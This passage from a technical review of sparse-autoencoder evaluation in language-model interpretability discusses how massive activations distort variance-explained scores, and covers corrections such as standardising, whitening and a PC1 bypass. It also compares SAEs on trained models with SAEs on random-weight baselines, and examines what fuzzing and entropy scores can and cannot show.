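Normalising also removes any information in the activations' lengths. A paper should therefore state whether its FVE refers to normalised activations or to the original ones, with lengths restored.

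### Standardising each coordinate

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives all coordinates equal weight. The best evidence for this correction comes from an earlier form of the problem, which concerned cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two activations are. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel split this measure into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

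Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's contribution to similarity over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of the language model XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates supplied 97%. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the top three supplied less than 8%. The dominant coordinates also largely determined which pairs looked alike. After the researchers removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the recomputed similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones.

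These coordinates did not affect the models' behaviour in proportion to their dominance. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates had very little effect, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT. They tested only the last four layers, where little of the network remains to use the values. Their result is therefore compatible with Sun, Chen and colleagues' finding that zeroing massive activations where they first appear does severe damage.

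Timkey and van Schijndel then compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs. Standardising worked best and helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary a lot. Removing the mean and the top seven principal components gave poor results in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. After standardising, late layers matched the ratings about as well as middle ones, so the measure had caused their apparent loss of word meaning.

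Standardising coordinates before computing an FVE works poorly when a coordinate is very large on a few tokens. Suppose a coordinate has the value 2,500 on one token in 128 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the others. Its overall standard deviation is about 220, so after standardising, its standard deviation on the ordinary tokens is only about 0.002. The coordinate's own score still depends almost entirely on the rare token, although the coordinate now has no more weight in the overall FVE than any of the thousands of others. Standardising after excluding tokens with unusually long activation vectors avoids this problem. A paper should also report which sample was used to compute the standard deviations.

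### Whitening

Whitening rescales the principal components instead of the coordinates, so that all of them have the same variance. After full whitening, the FVE is therefore an unweighted average of the FVEs along the components:

whitened FVE = (1/d) Σ FVEᵢ

Dividing each principal component by its standard deviation gives all components equal weight, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions, PC1's weight falls to 1/4,096. The weakest component gets the same weight, even if it contains only noise, and its variance is hard to estimate from a small sample. Implementations therefore usually add a constant ε to each component's variance λᵢ and divide the component by √(λᵢ + ε).

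The choice of the constant ε can greatly change what whitening does. Delisle and Tan set ε to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the other 3,583 components together have only 0.112% of the variance, so at most 11 of them can exceed ε. The rest largely keep their relative sizes, and whitening mainly shrinks PC1. A whitened score is therefore hard to interpret without the value of ε and the number of components above it.

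### Scoring the directions outside PC1

Content FVE needs no new training and no cut-off for token length, and it leaves everything outside PC1 in its original units.

The corrected score can still mislead if a second direction dominates the remaining variance. To check for this, one can compute w₂/(1 − w₁), the second component's share of the variance outside PC1. In Pythia-160M, this share is about 9% after layer 6 and 15% after layer 10. If it were much higher, computing the score with one, two, five and ten components removed would show how much the result depends on the number removed.

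There is also no reason to remove PC1 just because it comes first. At a layer without massive activations, PC1 may be an ordinary part of the content, so the detection procedure should come before this correction. The report should also include the FVE along PC1, since an SAE that reconstructs PC1 poorly can disrupt the model.

PC1 can also help correct a ranking of latents. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of those in use. Among the remaining latents, 77.5% to 96% of the top 50 recurred in another training run. The new top 50 were also more useful for changing behaviour. Delisle and Tan edited five latents to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. The success rate rose from 0% to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, where the original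 ranking had worked, it stayed at 65%.

### Training without PC1

The most thorough correction changes the SAE itself. Delisle and Tan call it a bypass:

1. Compute the mean and PC1 from a sample of training activations.
2. Subtract the mean and the PC1 part from each activation.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. When reconstructing, add back the mean and the activation's original PC1 part.

The model still receives its massive activations, but the SAE no longer uses latents to represent them. Content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen, by 5% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 1% to 2% in the other seven models. The bypass carries one extra number per token, the value along PC1. When Delisle and Tan reduced the number of active latents to 63 to offset this, Qwen kept over 99% of the improvement, and the three other models they tested kept 68% to 80%.

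They also compared the bypass with SAEs trained on activations altered in other ways. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B, scored on all tokens in the original units. The last column is the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Training activations | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.00040 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Long activations left out | 0.315 | 253 | 2.866 |
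| Each activation normalised | 0.00059 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
| Whitened | 0.00096 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| PC1 removed and added back (63 latents) | 0.00025 | 0.202 | 2.465 |

Whitening reduces content error by 39% and the bypass by 38%, and the two give practically the same loss. But whitening raises total error to 2.4 times the standard value, while the bypass lowers it by more than a third. About three quarters of the whitened SAE's error lies along PC1, because shrinking PC1 reduces the training penalty for errors there. FVE along PC1 is still about 99.9%. Ranking these two SAEs by total FVE would show a nearly fourfold difference in error that has no visible effect on predictions.

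Whitening does not always help. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, it slightly increased content error. Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), whom Delisle and Tan cite, found that whitening improves sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents predict a property of the text, but worsens reconstruction.

Leaving out long activations is harmless when scoring an SAE but risky when training one, because an SAE trained without them reconstructs them very badly. In GPT-2, using such an SAE on every token gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. It is safer to pass the long activations through unchanged when inserting this kind of SAE into a model. Normalising also made the Qwen SAE worse, perhaps because the offset in the mean makes up most of each normalised vector.

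The bypass helps little where PC1 is weak. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the share of the top 50 latents that recur fell from 96% to 92% with the bypass. Interpretability scores for the most important latents rose with the bypass in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but fell from about 0.83 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because tiles that are active almost only on the start marker are easy to describe.

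A bypass SAE can be compared with a standard one on content FVE, provided the extra number is counted in the bypass SAE's budget. Their total FVEs are not comparable, because the bypass SAE is given PC1 and does not have to reconstruct it.

### What the model still needs

A direction that distorts the score may still be essential to the network. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's value along PC1 with a single average, the loss rose in all eight models they tested. The increase ranged from 0.18 nats in Gemma-2-2B to 5.9 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to random directions raised the loss by at most 0.013 nats.

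Early layers can depend on PC1 even more. When Delisle and Tan removed it from the output of one early feed-forward block in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring the original PC1 value at layer 16 lowered the loss only to 10.82. By then, the layers in between had already produced wrong outputs without it.

These experiments show that the model depends on the values, but not whether the values carry information about the text. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) tested this in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*. They fine-tuned eight language models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then tried to do each task using only the coordinate with the largest variance, by checking whether its value was above or below a threshold.

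| Model | Average accuracy, whole activation | Average accuracy, one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

GPT-2 needed little more than one coordinate. With only its largest coordinate, Pythia-410M lost no performance on one task but did worse than guessing on another. BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Pythia-70M did poorly on most tasks with only their largest coordinate, though BERT's fifth-largest was nearly enough for one of them.

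The result is strong evidence that an outlier dimension can encode the answer to a task, but the models had been trained for that task. Most of the outlier dimensions existed before this training, which may have encoded the answer in them. In Delisle and Tan's models, which had no such training, a classifier that used only PC1 did barely better than guessing. Removing an outlier dimension from the score is therefore much riskier after task-specific training.

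*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, a 2026 workshop paper by Deng, Jin and colleagues, poses a broader challenge. They added a second path alongside an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This path has only 24 directions but can use all of them on every token. It captured the top principal components and outlier dimensions, and the SAE had up to 84% fewer dense latents. Removing what the path had learned raised the model's loss 7.5-fold and reduced the accuracy of classifying questions by topic from 98.7% to chance.

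Removing the top 24 principal components raised the loss only 2.8-fold, although Deng and colleagues describe the two sets of directions as geometrically almost identical. Either the small difference between them matters a great deal, or the two removals differ in how much they take out. The 7.5-fold rise probably reflects more than lost information. Gemma-2-2B's loss on Delisle and Tan's text is about 3.0 nats, so a 7.5-fold rise would bring it to over 22, while guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give only about 12.5. A model with such a high loss puts high probability on wrong tokens, which suggests that the removal pushed later layers far outside their normal range. The topic result is better evidence that the dense component carries content.

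A content score can therefore reasonably leave out the overall mean, the nearly constant part of massive activations, and a PC1 that comes from them. It can also leave out position if the claim is about something else. All of these must stay in the activation whenever a reconstruction goes back into the model. A larger dense component, like the one Deng and colleagues found, should stay in the score, because leaving it out could hide information about topic. A probe trained only on the part to be removed can test whether that part carries information about a particular property. If the probe does clearly better than guessing, that part needs its own score.

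### Why a corrected score still weights by size

Removing the most extreme directions doesn't make the remaining variance proportional to importance. Suppose a network stores one yes-or-no feature as +10 or −10 along one direction and another as +1 or −1 along a second. If both answers are equally common, the first feature accounts for about 99% of the variance. The output layer can use both features equally well by giving the second a weight ten times as large. A reconstruction that keeps only the first feature still has an FVE of about 0.99.

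Trained networks do develop such differences. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Its variance kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, while they were learning the hard one.

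Keeping only the top two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. Reading the hard feature required at least four components. An analyst who looked only at the largest components would conclude that the network computes something much simpler than it does.

To check that these directions drive the output, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along each feature's direction. This reversed the network's answer for that feature on every input, and it didn't affect the answer for the other feature unless the shift was extremely large. A smaller shift was enough for the hard feature. The same squared error can therefore change the network's answers more when it lies along a low-variance direction.

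Difficulty is only one of the things that affect how much variance a feature explains. Features that were rare in the training data explained less variance than common ones. In transformers that output several answers in sequence, features reported earlier generally explained more, and so did features with more possible values. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the hard and easy features but didn't close it.

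The pattern has exceptions. In ResNets, a common type of image network, shape accounted for more variance than colour in pictures of single objects, although colour was easier to learn. In the small networks, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance when they were trained with Adam, a widely used training method, and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A score that gave extra weight to low-variance directions would therefore sometimes be wrong too. Whitening would give the two features in the ±10 and ±1 example equal weight, but it would give the same weight to directions that the network does not use.

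Lampinen and colleagues chose the features themselves and trained mostly small networks to output them, so the size of the effect in large language models is unknown. Their results still show that a feature that explains little of the variance does not necessarily play a minor role in the computation.

### Measuring the change in the model's loss

A complementary check is to replace the activations with their reconstructions, run the remaining layers and measure how much the prediction loss rises. This measures errors by their effect on the model's predictions, regardless of their size. Delisle and Tan did this for nine models, five of which are in the table.

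| Model | Total FVU | Content FVU | Rise in loss, standard SAE | Rise in loss, bypass SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 | 0.065 |

Neither version of FVU predicts the rise in loss across models. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU of the five models, but its loss rises more than twice as much as GPT-2's. Gemma has the highest total FVU but the smallest rise in loss with a standard SAE. Within Qwen, the bypass reduces content error by 34% and the rise in loss by 44%.

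An error's effect on a model depends on its direction as well as its size. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) errors with random changes of the same length to the model's activations. The SAE errors altered the model's predictions much more than changes in completely random directions did. Random changes with the same covariance as real activations had effects much closer to those of the SAE errors, although the match varied by layer.

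The raw rise in loss is more informative than the percentage of loss "recovered" that some papers give. If deleting the activation raises the loss from 2 to 13 nats, and replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss to only 3, the SAE recovers 10 of the 11 nats, or 91%. Yet a rise of one nat means that the model gives the correct token, on average, little more than a third of its former probability. Reporting the KL divergence also helps, because it measures how far the whole set of predicted probabilities has moved, whereas the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token and can stay the same while the model's other predictions change.

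A small change in loss cannot replace the FVE either. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim note that they generally have a large squared error but a small KL divergence. Such an SAE may preserve the predictions by causing different computations in the later layers than the original activation would have. Its low loss is then evidence that it preserves the model's output, but not that its dictionary describes what the layer contains.

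## Comparing with an untrained transformer

An SAE can reconstruct a layer well, even on a corrected score, and still describe structure that was there before the network was trained. To test for this, researchers repeat the analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. The texts, architecture, SAE training and scoring stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the weights. If the scores are equal, the trained network's score is not evidence that the SAE found anything the network learned.

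The two dictionaries can have the same FVE and the same average interpretability score but contain very different kinds of latents, so equal scores do not mean the dictionaries are equally good.

### Five versions of Pythia

Heap and colleagues presented the main study of this baseline at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They compared five versions of each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) and in their other weights.

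| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Initialisation | As they were before training | As they were before training |
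| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the control, the word "security" has a different vector every time it occurs, so nothing in the activations identifies it. Descriptions of the control's latents should therefore score no better than chance.

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, or 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. They trained an SAE for every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, and every fourth layer of the largest. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used Llama-3.1-70B both to write the descriptions and to take the fuzzing test.

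A sample of 100 latents is large enough to detect fairly small differences. Heap and colleagues list scores for 16 latents from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 0.11. An average over 100 latents then has a standard error of about 0.01, so a gap of more than about 0.03 between two SAEs is unlikely to be chance.

### Where trained and random models overlap

In the smallest model, the random versions score relatively low on fuzzing. The gap between the trained and random versions narrows as models get larger, and in the largest model their results overlap, while the control stays near chance. Fuzzing scores fall with depth in the models with up to 410 million parameters, but show no overall fall in the 1-billion-parameter model.

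Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because larger dictionaries have more specific latents. But when they varied the number of latents in the 160-million-parameter model from 16 to 128 times the number of activation dimensions, the scores remained stable, which counts against this explanation.

FVE shows a broadly similar pattern. The random versions' FVE is generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's, which is often far lower. The two re-randomised versions resemble the trained model more than the network at initialisation does. Heap and colleagues attribute this to the size of the weights, which changes during training but not during re-randomising.

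Being closer to the trained model than to the control is a lenient standard, because the control destroys all information about the text. An untrained transformer could meet this standard and still have a clearly lower FVE than the trained model. Papers that use this baseline should report the difference in FVE between the two models.

A dominant PC1 can also distort the comparison. Massive activations develop during training, so an untrained copy probably lacks them. Suppose PC1 accounts for 95% of the variance in the trained model and 5% in the untrained one, and both SAEs reconstruct it perfectly. If the content FVE is 0.60 in the trained model and 0.70 in the untrained one, the total FVEs are 0.98 and 0.72. The trained model's SAE has a much higher total FVE even though it reconstructs the other directions worse. Content FVE is the safer measure, with PC1 computed separately for each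 model.

Each FVE is a fraction of the variance in its own network's activations, so the difference between the trained and random models' FVEs is not a fraction of either variance. For example, FVEs of 0.80 for the trained model and 0.70 for the random one do not mean that training accounts for 10% of the variance.

Heap and colleagues also give individual results for two randomly chosen latents per layer in each version of the largest model. The next table shows the average fuzzing scores (AUROC) of these latents over the earlier and later layers.

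| Version | Layers 0, 4, 8 and 12 | Layers 16, 20, 24 and 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Initialisation | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Each figure is the average of only eight latents, so gaps of less than about 0.1 could be chance. Over all layers, the trained model averages 0.85 and the three random versions average between 0.84 and 0.87. If the trends across layers are real, the trained model's latents are harder to describe in deeper layers, while the random models' latents are slightly easier. Averaging over layers hides both trends.

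The overlap appears with more than one choice of SAE settings. Heap and colleagues got similar results for the two model sizes they tested with ten times as many training tokens. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they also tried a very small SAE, with only four active latents and twice as many latents as dimensions. Its FVE was clearly worse, but its fuzzing scores stayed about the same. A good fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence of either good reconstruction or learned structure. Fuzzing scores do respond to some failures, since they declined sharply with depth when an SAE was trained on only a million tokens.

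### Why a random network can score well

A network with random weights still computes a fixed function of its input. If a token has the same embedding every time it occurs, its activations at later layers will have something in common, and an SAE can assign latents to individual tokens. For the fuzzing score, this consistency evidently matters more than training does. The fully re-randomised model has consistent embeddings and scores about as well as the trained model. The control has trained weights but no consistent embeddings, and it scores at chance.

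Language is also sparse, in that any one word or topic is absent from most passages. Heap and colleagues show with a short derivation that multiplying by a matrix preserves this kind of sparsity. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set. With the directions as the columns of a matrix D, their strengths in a list z that is mostly zeros, and a little noise ε,

x = Dz + ε

Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

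Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The output is also a sum of a few directions, the columns of WD, with the same strengths as in the input. A dictionary with those columns could represent the output as sparsely as D represents the input, whether W is trained or random.

Real networks also apply non-linear functions, such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling the input doubles the output. If one direction d with strength z accounts for nearly all of an input, the output is therefore about z times the network's output for d, so the same strength carries over to another direction. When several directions are active together, the ReLU can mix them, so this scaling explains only part of what happens.

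In a toy example, Heap and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of three features whose strengths were usually small but occasionally very large, and mixed them by projecting them into two dimensions. On a plot, the points formed arms, one for each feature. After the points passed through a random two-layer ReLU network, the arms were still there, with fewer points between them. This suggests that random layers may sharpen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

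A larger experiment used 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active in each sample. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on these vectors and on the outputs of a random two-layer network that took them as input. As a control, they did the same with Gaussian noise of equal mean and standard deviation, which has no sparse structure. They then compared how sparse an SAE could be at a given FVE.

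The SAEs were much sparser on the structured vectors than on the noise before the vectors passed through the random network, but afterwards the difference was small. If random layers only preserved structure, the large difference should have persisted. Instead, the network's outputs seem to have fairly high apparent sparsity whatever the input, so a good curve of FVE against sparsity need not reflect structure in the data.

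Heap and colleagues tested SAEs on real language data using GloVe, which assigns one fixed vector to each of 400,000 words. SAEs did better on these vectors than on matched noise, but the gap was smaller than in the artificial data. Both the word vectors and the noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random two-layer network, which again fits the idea that random layers add apparent sparsity.

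These experiments make both explanations plausible, but Heap and colleagues leave open which accounts for more of the results in full transformers. The word-vector test used a single random seed, and none of the small networks had attention or a residual stream.

### How widely a latent's activity spreads

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues took the passages where a latent is most active and calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each token type t. The entropy of these shares,

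H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

is zero if the latent responds to only one token type and grows as its activity spreads over more types. Their values seem to be rescaled, because many control latents that respond to a wide variety of tokens are at about 0.5, whereas even two equally active types would give 0.69 in natural logarithms.

The next table gives averages for the same latents as before.

| Version | Entropy, layers 0 to 12 | Entropy, layers 16 to 28 |
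|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised throughout | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Initialisation | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers, the trained model's entropy is about six to seven times that of the random versions, far too large a gap to be chance even with eight latents each. In the larger samples too, entropy rises with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones.

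In the fully re-randomised model, a latent at layer 24 responds only to the word "vegetables" and has a fuzzing score of 0.96. In the version with trained embeddings, a latent at layer 28 responds only to the ampersand and scores 1.00. Such latents raise the average because they are easy to describe and their descriptions are easy to apply. In the trained model, a latent at layer 20 responds to parts of many different surnames, with an entropy of 0.64, and still scores 0.90.

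Some random latents score well even when they respond to unrelated words. One latent in the network at initialisation scores 0.92 with a description that lists "core", "climbing", "bot" and "filtration". Another, in a re-randomised model, scores 0.95 with the description "polite expressions of gratitude", although all five passages listed for it contain the letters "cou", as in "couple". The fuzzing test can therefore give a high score to a description that only lists words or that seems wrong.

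High entropy alone is not a sign of meaning. The control's latents respond to many unrelated tokens, so their entropy in the later layers is as high as in the trained model. High entropy is informative when combined with a high fuzzing score. Heap and colleagues found latents with both in the trained model, whereas in the random versions the score tended to fall as entropy rose.

Entropy can also fail to show that a trained latent depends on context. A latent that responds to "the" only in mathematical writing has an entropy of zero, the same as one that responds to every "the". Comparing a latent's activity on the same token in different contexts would distinguish the two.

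Average scores can hide a large difference between dictionaries. Suppose 80% of a random model's latents respond to one token and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.60. In a trained model, 30% respond to one token and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.85. Both dictionaries average 0.88. Scoring single-token latents separately from the rest would reveal the gap between 0.60 and 0.85.

### Why loss recovered is uninformative here

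With L for the original loss, L_SAE for the loss with the reconstruction in place and L_zero for the loss with the activation set to zero, the loss-recovered score is

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

The formula works only if the model predicts much worse without the activation, but a random model predicts badly with or without it. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, and a random model does no better. Suppose its loss is 10.90 with the original activation and 10.92 with the SAE's reconstruction. The same SAE would then score 60% if zeroing the activation gives a loss of 10.95, −100% if it gives 10.91, and 140% if it gives 10.85.

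Heap and colleagues therefore treat loss recovered as meaningful only for the trained model. The random model can't serve as a baseline for it, so a high value in the trained model has to be judged in other ways. KL divergence could still measure how much the reconstruction changes the random model's output, but a small divergence would only show that the SAE preserves an arbitrary output.

### Results that favour trained models

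Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier compared an SAE with a random baseline in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs on the feed-forward block of a one-layer transformer, and made the random version of the transformer by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. This keeps the same values but destroys their arrangement.

Heap and colleagues cite this study as a case where automated scores distinguished the two models, but the results were mixed. The shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. Some of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token, and the rest responded to a confusing mixture. Bricken and colleagues called a latent "single token" if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. Among the remaining latents, the trained model's scored higher, while the shuffled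 model's scored about as well as individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

The one-layer result therefore agrees with the entropy results for Pythia. In both cases, an overall score fails to separate trained from random weights, but excluding the single-token latents reveals a difference. The trained model did better when people scored the latents by hand, but part of that score depended on whether a latent had sensible effects on the model's predictions, a test that a shuffled model is bound to fail.

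Patterns in the text alone cannot easily explain a latent's effects on the model's predictions. An SAE learns only from the activations at one point in the network and never uses the later weights. Bricken and colleagues therefore reason that if a latent for Arabic text also makes Arabic tokens more likely to come next, this agreement must come from the model. They had a language model predict, from a latent's description, which tokens the latent would make more likely. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model's latents, 53% for its neurons and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled model.

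*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) provides a different kind of contrary evidence, from board games. It used two small transformers, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. Neither was given a picture of the board, but earlier work had shown that the position of the pieces can be read from their activations. The true board is known at every move, so researchers can check latents against facts such as "there is a knight on f3" without relying on a language model's descriptions.

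One of their measures, coverage, treats each latent as a detector that is on or off. For each fact about the board, it takes the highest F1 score of any latent, and it averages these scores over all the facts. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of true cases detected. If 16 positions have a knight on f3, and a latent is on in eight of them and in two other positions, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. The other measure, board reconstruction, collects the latents that were right at least 95% of the time on 1,000 games and tests how well they recover the board in another 1,000.

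According to Heap and colleagues' summary of the study, SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from ones with random weights. They suggest that the difference from their own results comes from the data. Sparse patterns in language, such as rare words, tend to match meaningful concepts, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

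But the two studies also used different measures. A latent can score well on fuzzing by responding to one token, while most facts about a chess board depend on many earlier moves. A random network can pass on the latest move without computing where the pieces are. We could separate the two explanations by running the fuzzing test on the chess models, or by testing language latents against known facts that do not depend on the current word. Coverage still needs a random baseline, since a latent that responds only to the move "Nf3" would detect some of the positions with a knight on f3.

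These results are consistent with the narrower claim that Heap and colleagues make. They state that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and that their own results concern only what aggregate scores can establish. The entropy results, the predicted tokens and the board games all suggest that SAEs do capture more, but an FVE or an average fuzzing score can't demonstrate it.

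### Choosing the untrained baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating the comparison as a statistical test, in which an interpretability method is applied to many randomised versions of a network to see whether the result from the real network stands out from theirs. As alternatives to full randomisation, it lists resetting only one block, using partly trained checkpoints, rotating the activations and shuffling labels. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because it had not corrected for the number of tests.

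These options suit different claims. Resetting one block tests what that block learned, given the rest of the trained model. Comparing with a partly trained checkpoint tests what emerged later in training. Shuffling labels suits the FVE of a hypothesised variable, such as part of speech, because it shows how much variance random groups of the same sizes would explain. Rotating the activations is useful for claims about individual coordinates but not for a pooled FVE, which stays the same if the dictionary rotates with them.

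For an SAE's FVE or interpretability score, the following procedure avoids the main pitfalls:

1. Decide whether to keep the trained embeddings. Random embeddings test whether the score depends on anything learned. Trained embeddings test whether it depends on what the later layers learned. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) shows why the choice matters, since transformers whose other weights stayed random could learn some algorithmic tasks from training the embeddings alone. Running both versions separates the two contributions.
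2. Preserve the size of the weights. For a matrix with n entries, mean μ and variance σ², the expected sum of squares is n(μ² + σ²), so matching the mean and variance keeps the overall norm about the same. Shuffling the entries keeps it exactly, along with any unusually large weights. The network at initialisation is a useful addition, but its weights can be of a very different size.
3. Train a new SAE on each version, with the same texts, number of latents and L0. Reusing the trained model's SAE would test whether it transfers to other activations, which is a different question.
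4. Measure PC1's share of the variance in every version, and report content FVE where PC1 dominates in any of them.
5. Report each layer separately. Early activations are still close to the embeddings, so a similar score there is less surprising than one in a late layer.
6. Give the entropy alongside the interpretability score, or score single-token latents separately.
7. Use several random copies. If b of B copies score at least as high as the trained model, the usual p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), so a value of 0.05 requires at least 19 copies.

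Using 19 random copies is practical only for small models. Heap and colleagues needed about an hour on one A100 GPU for each version of the 70-million-parameter model, but about 70 hours for each version of the largest, so 19 copies would take about 1,330 hours. With two or three copies, a paper can still report the range of their scores to show whether the gap to the trained model is larger than the variation between random ones.

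## Comparing with random directions, clusters and principal components

To test whether an SAE's dictionary is any better than an arbitrary one, researchers keep the trained network and replace the dictionary with something cruder, such as random directions, clusters or principal components. Comparing with an untrained network doesn't test this. If the cruder method scores about as well, the SAE's score is not evidence that its directions are the network's own features.

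### Artificial data with known directions

In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, four SAE designs all had an FVE of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. A direction counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The other three designs were BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token; JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes.

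Much of the gap between FVE and recovery arises because some directions occur far more often than others. The most common directions were active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, with the rest spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8% of directions therefore account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE that finds only the common directions can explain more than half the variance.

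This doesn't explain why TopK, which found the directions behind nearly all the variance, had no higher FVE than the others. The encoder may be limiting FVE. About 20 directions are active at once in only 100 dimensions, and random directions overlap by chance. By a rough calculation, about 40 inactive directions look at least as strong as a typical active one. An encoder that checks each direction separately will therefore choose many wrong latents, even if the dictionary is right.

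The same calculation for Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 latents active in 2,304 dimensions, gives only about five such absent directions alongside the 160 active ones. The artificial data may therefore be harder than real activations in this respect, but it is easier in another, because its directions occur independently of each other. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's near-perfect recovery of equally frequent directions to its strict limit on active latents.

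They also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark whose features form hierarchies and tend to occur together. Recovery in the next table is the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest latent.

| Design | FVE, 20 active latents | Recovery | FVE, 100 active latents | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
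| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

A high FVE again goes with poor recovery in several rows. Two SAEs had an FVE of about 0.89, but recovery was 0.49 in one and 0.64 in the other. Still, ranking all eight SAEs by FVE gives the same order as ranking them by recovery, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. FVE can therefore be useful for comparing SAEs on the same data even when its absolute value is misleading.

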